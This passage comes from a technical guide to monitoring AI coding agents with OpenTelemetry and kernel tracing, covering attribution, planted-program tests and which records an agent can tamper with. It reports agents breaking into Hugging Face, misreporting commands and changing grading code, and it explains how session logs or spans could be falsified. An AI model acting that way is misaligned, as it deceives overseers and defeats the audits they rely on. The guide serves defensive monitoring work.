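  claude_code.tool.execution          14:03:11 to 14:03:53
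  └── postgres                        14:03:13 to 17:03:13

a new trace                           21 November
  cleanup.sh                          02:00:00 to 02:00:04
      link to claude_code.tool.execution in trace 0af7…319c
```

A monitoring program can create a span for PostgreSQL. It waits for the kernel's exit event, then creates the span with the correct times, because OpenTelemetry lets a program set the start and end times explicitly, even when the start has already passed. The span doesn't appear in the trace until the database stops. Until then, the call's own span lists the database among the processes that outlived the call.

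The nightly job has its own trace, with a span link back to the call. OpenTelemetry's introductory page *Traces* recommends links for queued work whose start time can't be predicted. The call's span ended hours earlier and can't take a new link, so the later span has to store the link. Someone who opens the afternoon's trace may see no sign of the nightly run unless their software also searches for links that point to that trace.

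OpenTelemetry also has two span kinds for delayed work. A `PRODUCER` span describes the scheduling of an operation. It often ends before the matching `CONSUMER` span does, and may end before that span starts. The monitor could record the `crontab` command as a producer and each night's run as a consumer.

To link the job to the call that scheduled it, the monitor can save the new crontab line from step 4 with that call's trace and span IDs. When cron starts `/home/dev/shop/cleanup.sh`, the monitor looks up the line and adds the link. The link shows which call scheduled the job, but not who wrote the version of `cleanup.sh` that ran that night.

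### Events without a known cause

Some events won't match any call. At 02:00, the monitor might record these:

```text
02:00:00   cleanup.sh   started by cron      call-17, through the crontab line
02:00:00   backup.sh    started by cron      no known cause
02:10:14   python3      started by systemd   no known cause
```

`backup.sh` is probably the developer's own job, and the Python program could be anything. If the monitor deletes the last two lines, the record looks complete when it isn't. Assigning them to the nearest tool call would be worse, because an investigator might then blame the agent for the developer's backup. Putting them in an "unattributed" group in the trace avoids both mistakes.

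Further information can also reveal the cause of an unattributed event, as when Kimm and colleagues looked up their unidentified processes in `/proc`. If the share of unattributed events rises sharply after an update, say from 2% to 30%, something in the monitoring has probably stopped working.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent runtime environment, includes a completeness check on its own records. For each operation, the check lists the records that should exist and flags any that are missing. The design stores only explicit links between records, from a model call through the tool it used to the resource that changed. The paper doesn't claim that these links show why the model acted.

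To keep unattributed events visible, the tracer has to record more than the harness's descendants. It also needs at least the programs that cron, systemd and Docker's engine start, some of which will be unrelated to the agent.

### Testing a record with planted programs

An operator can find out how much a record misses by having an agent run programs whose behaviour is already known. The set should include the cases that cause trouble:

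- a program that exits within a few milliseconds
- a worker process that never calls exec
- a server that detaches with `setsid`
- a download that follows a redirect
- two identical commands in parallel calls
- a container that Docker's engine starts
- a cron job due two minutes after the session ends
- a git hook that runs at the next commit

Each planted program writes its PID, start time and the call it belongs to to a separate file, which serves as the answer key. The monitoring software must not have access to it.

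Suppose the operator plants 20 programs. The record contains 17 of them and links 14 to the right call:

```text
coverage               17 / 20 = 85%
attribution accuracy   14 / 17 = 82%
both together          14 / 20 = 70%
```

Coverage is the share of planted programs that appear anywhere in the record. Attribution accuracy is measured only among those programs, so a record could score 100% on accuracy while missing most of the programs that ran. The last figure is how often the record leads from an event to the correct call, which is likely what an investigator wants to know.

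With only 20 programs, these figures are rough. If the programs were a random sample of what agents run, the 95% confidence interval for true coverage would be about 62% to 97%, but the operator chose them for being difficult. Counting failures by type is more useful than the overall percentage. Three missed cron jobs point to one specific gap, whereas three missed short-lived programs suggest that the tracer is losing events.

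The test also needs decoys, which are programs the operator starts by hand while the agent is working. If the record links 2 of 10 decoys to the agent, the labeling is too broad. Without decoys, a system that attributed every process on the machine to the agent could score very well.

Cui and colleagues also tested Agent-Warden with a planted workload, but the workload covered only one scenario. Bao and colleagues call for a broader test of AgentLoupe, using known chains of events to reveal both missing and excessive labels.

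An operator with two independent records can also check one against the other without planting anything. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using transcripts of the agents' work and a separate copy of messages the agents had exchanged. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, but the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of the activity because many had small gaps. A check like this can't reveal anything missing from both records.

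The acceptable number of errors depends on the purpose. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of searching logs for cases where a coding agent deleted a database. Such cases are rare enough for a person to check every alarm by hand, so the search should above all avoid missing a case.

### Which records can the agent change?

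Planted programs test for accidental gaps in the records, not deliberate changes to them. Whether an agent can change a record depends on where the record is stored and what permissions the agent's commands have. The table assumes that these commands run under the developer's account with no sandbox.

| Record | With the developer's ordinary rights | With administrator rights |
|---|---|---|
| Harness's session files on the same machine | can edit or delete them | can edit or delete them |
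| Spans already on an outside server | can't edit them, but may be able to send false ones | the same |
| Kernel log on the same machine, owned by root | can't change it | can edit it and stop the tracer |
| Kernel events already on another machine | can't change them | can't change them, but can stop new ones |
| Log of a proxy on another machine | can't change it | can't change it |

The harness's own record can't be fully trusted, because the harness usually runs under the same account as the agent's commands. A command can therefore edit the session files, change the harness's settings or kill the harness before it sends its last spans. An agent could also do any of these by accident while cleaning up files or stopping processes.

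In the Hugging Face incident, some programs kept acting after the agents that had set them up stopped running. About 7% of the incident transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined misreported some of the commands the agents had run, though all the cases they found were small tests.

These agents were in an unusual situation, so the 7% isn't an estimate for everyday coding agents. But it shows that a record of tool calls can be false as well as incomplete. Full content logging wouldn't solve this if the harness receives a false account of what ran.

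Records from outside the agent's environment are a better basis for an audit, but they can still be tampered with. Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries at which AgentSight records events "tamper-proof", but that holds only while the agent can't gain control of the kernel or the program that loads the tracer. Cui and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, trusting the kernel, the eBPF system and the component that loads Agent-Warden, and treating the harness as untrusted.

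An operator still needs the harness's record to link processes to tool calls, but can check it against the outside record. For each call, a program compares the command in the span with the arguments in the first exec event of the call's control group. A mismatch is worth investigating but doesn't prove tampering, because a harness can change a command by accident. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* found that this happened in Claude Code sessions, where commands lost quotation marks.

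Spans from inside the sandbox need similar caution, since any program there can copy a `TRACEPARENT` value. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes how a service that doesn't trust an incoming trace context can start a new trace and link it to the old one. A collector could do the same with spans from the agent's programs, to keep false spans separate from the harness's own.

### Does a throwaway sandbox make detailed records unnecessary?

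Deleting the sandbox after each session stops the database, removes the nightly job and discards any stray files. If nothing the agent did can outlast the session, there seems to be little reason to record 200 compiler processes.

This argument works well for a sandbox with no network access and no folders shared with the host, because only the result leaves it and a developer can review that directly. Most coding agents, though, download packages, use access tokens and edit a project folder that the developer keeps. For those sessions, the most important records are those of what leaves the sandbox, namely the proxy's log and a comparison of every outgoing file.

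Even a sealed sandbox doesn't show how the agent reached its result. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which the logs of test runs showed behavior that the score didn't. Some agents found a bug's correct fix in the project's git history, and others changed the code that graded them. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that an agent that fails because of a syntax error gets the same score as one that fails because it deleted a git branch, although only the second would be dangerous in real use.

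They write about logs of prompts, tool calls and outputs, and an ordinary call-level trace would show many of their examples. Their argument supports keeping some record of what happens in a throwaway sandbox, but it does little to settle whether that record has to include every process.

A separate sandbox for each tool call would solve much of the attribution problem, because everything inside would belong to one call, but it would add a lot of overhead. In the tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured for AgentCgroup, starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, even with one container per task. The container images averaged 3.5 GB. The database would also stop after the first call, when later calls may still need it. A control group for each call inside one container links processes to calls in a similar way, with much less overhead.

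### Volume, privacy and upkeep

Records of program starts and exits take up little space. The scikit-learn build starts about 200 programs, each with a fork, an exec and an exit event. At 850 bytes per record, the average that Sekar and colleagues measured for auditd, these roughly 600 events take up about half a megabyte. File reads and writes make a log grow to gigabytes. An operator can reasonably keep all program and connection events and record file access only for sensitive places, such as folders with passwords and the files that start other programs.

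Much of the log will also be repetitive. In the AgentCgroup study, 85% of tasks with one model and 97% with the other included at least three consecutive Bash calls that ran the same test command, and one series had 56 repeats. These calls should produce nearly identical process trees, so a storage system could save one tree in full and only the differences for the rest.

How long to keep the records depends on when the scheduled jobs run. If an agent adds a job that runs on the first of each month and the operator deletes logs after two weeks, the log of the agent adding it will usually be gone before the job first runs. The results of step 4 are small enough to keep for as long as the job exists.

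Privacy is harder to manage than volume. AgentSight and AgentLoupe read model traffic before encryption, so their logs can contain the developer's prompts, source code and anything else the harness sends to the model. Both then send parts of this data to a second model for analysis. If another company runs that model, it receives data that the agent may never have sent it. Tracing the whole machine to catch the nightly job also records what the developer does outside the agent. On a shared or personal computer, it is better to run the agent in a separate virtual machine, where the operator can trace everything without recording the developer's other work.

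A team can avoid reading model traffic if its harness supplies reliable call identifiers, because the harness's own trace already links each identifier to a model request. The team can choose whether that trace stores the request's text.

Kernel-level tools also need regular maintenance. AgentLoupe requires Linux 5.17 or later, records system calls only on x86-64 processors, and needs the right encryption functions for each harness. AgentCgroup's memory controls depended on kernel changes that were still under review when the paper came out, although its wrapper for control groups needs only standard Linux features. Claude Code's span names may change between releases. An update to the kernel, the harness or the tracer can leave a gap in the records without producing an error, so an operator should rerun the planted programs after each one.
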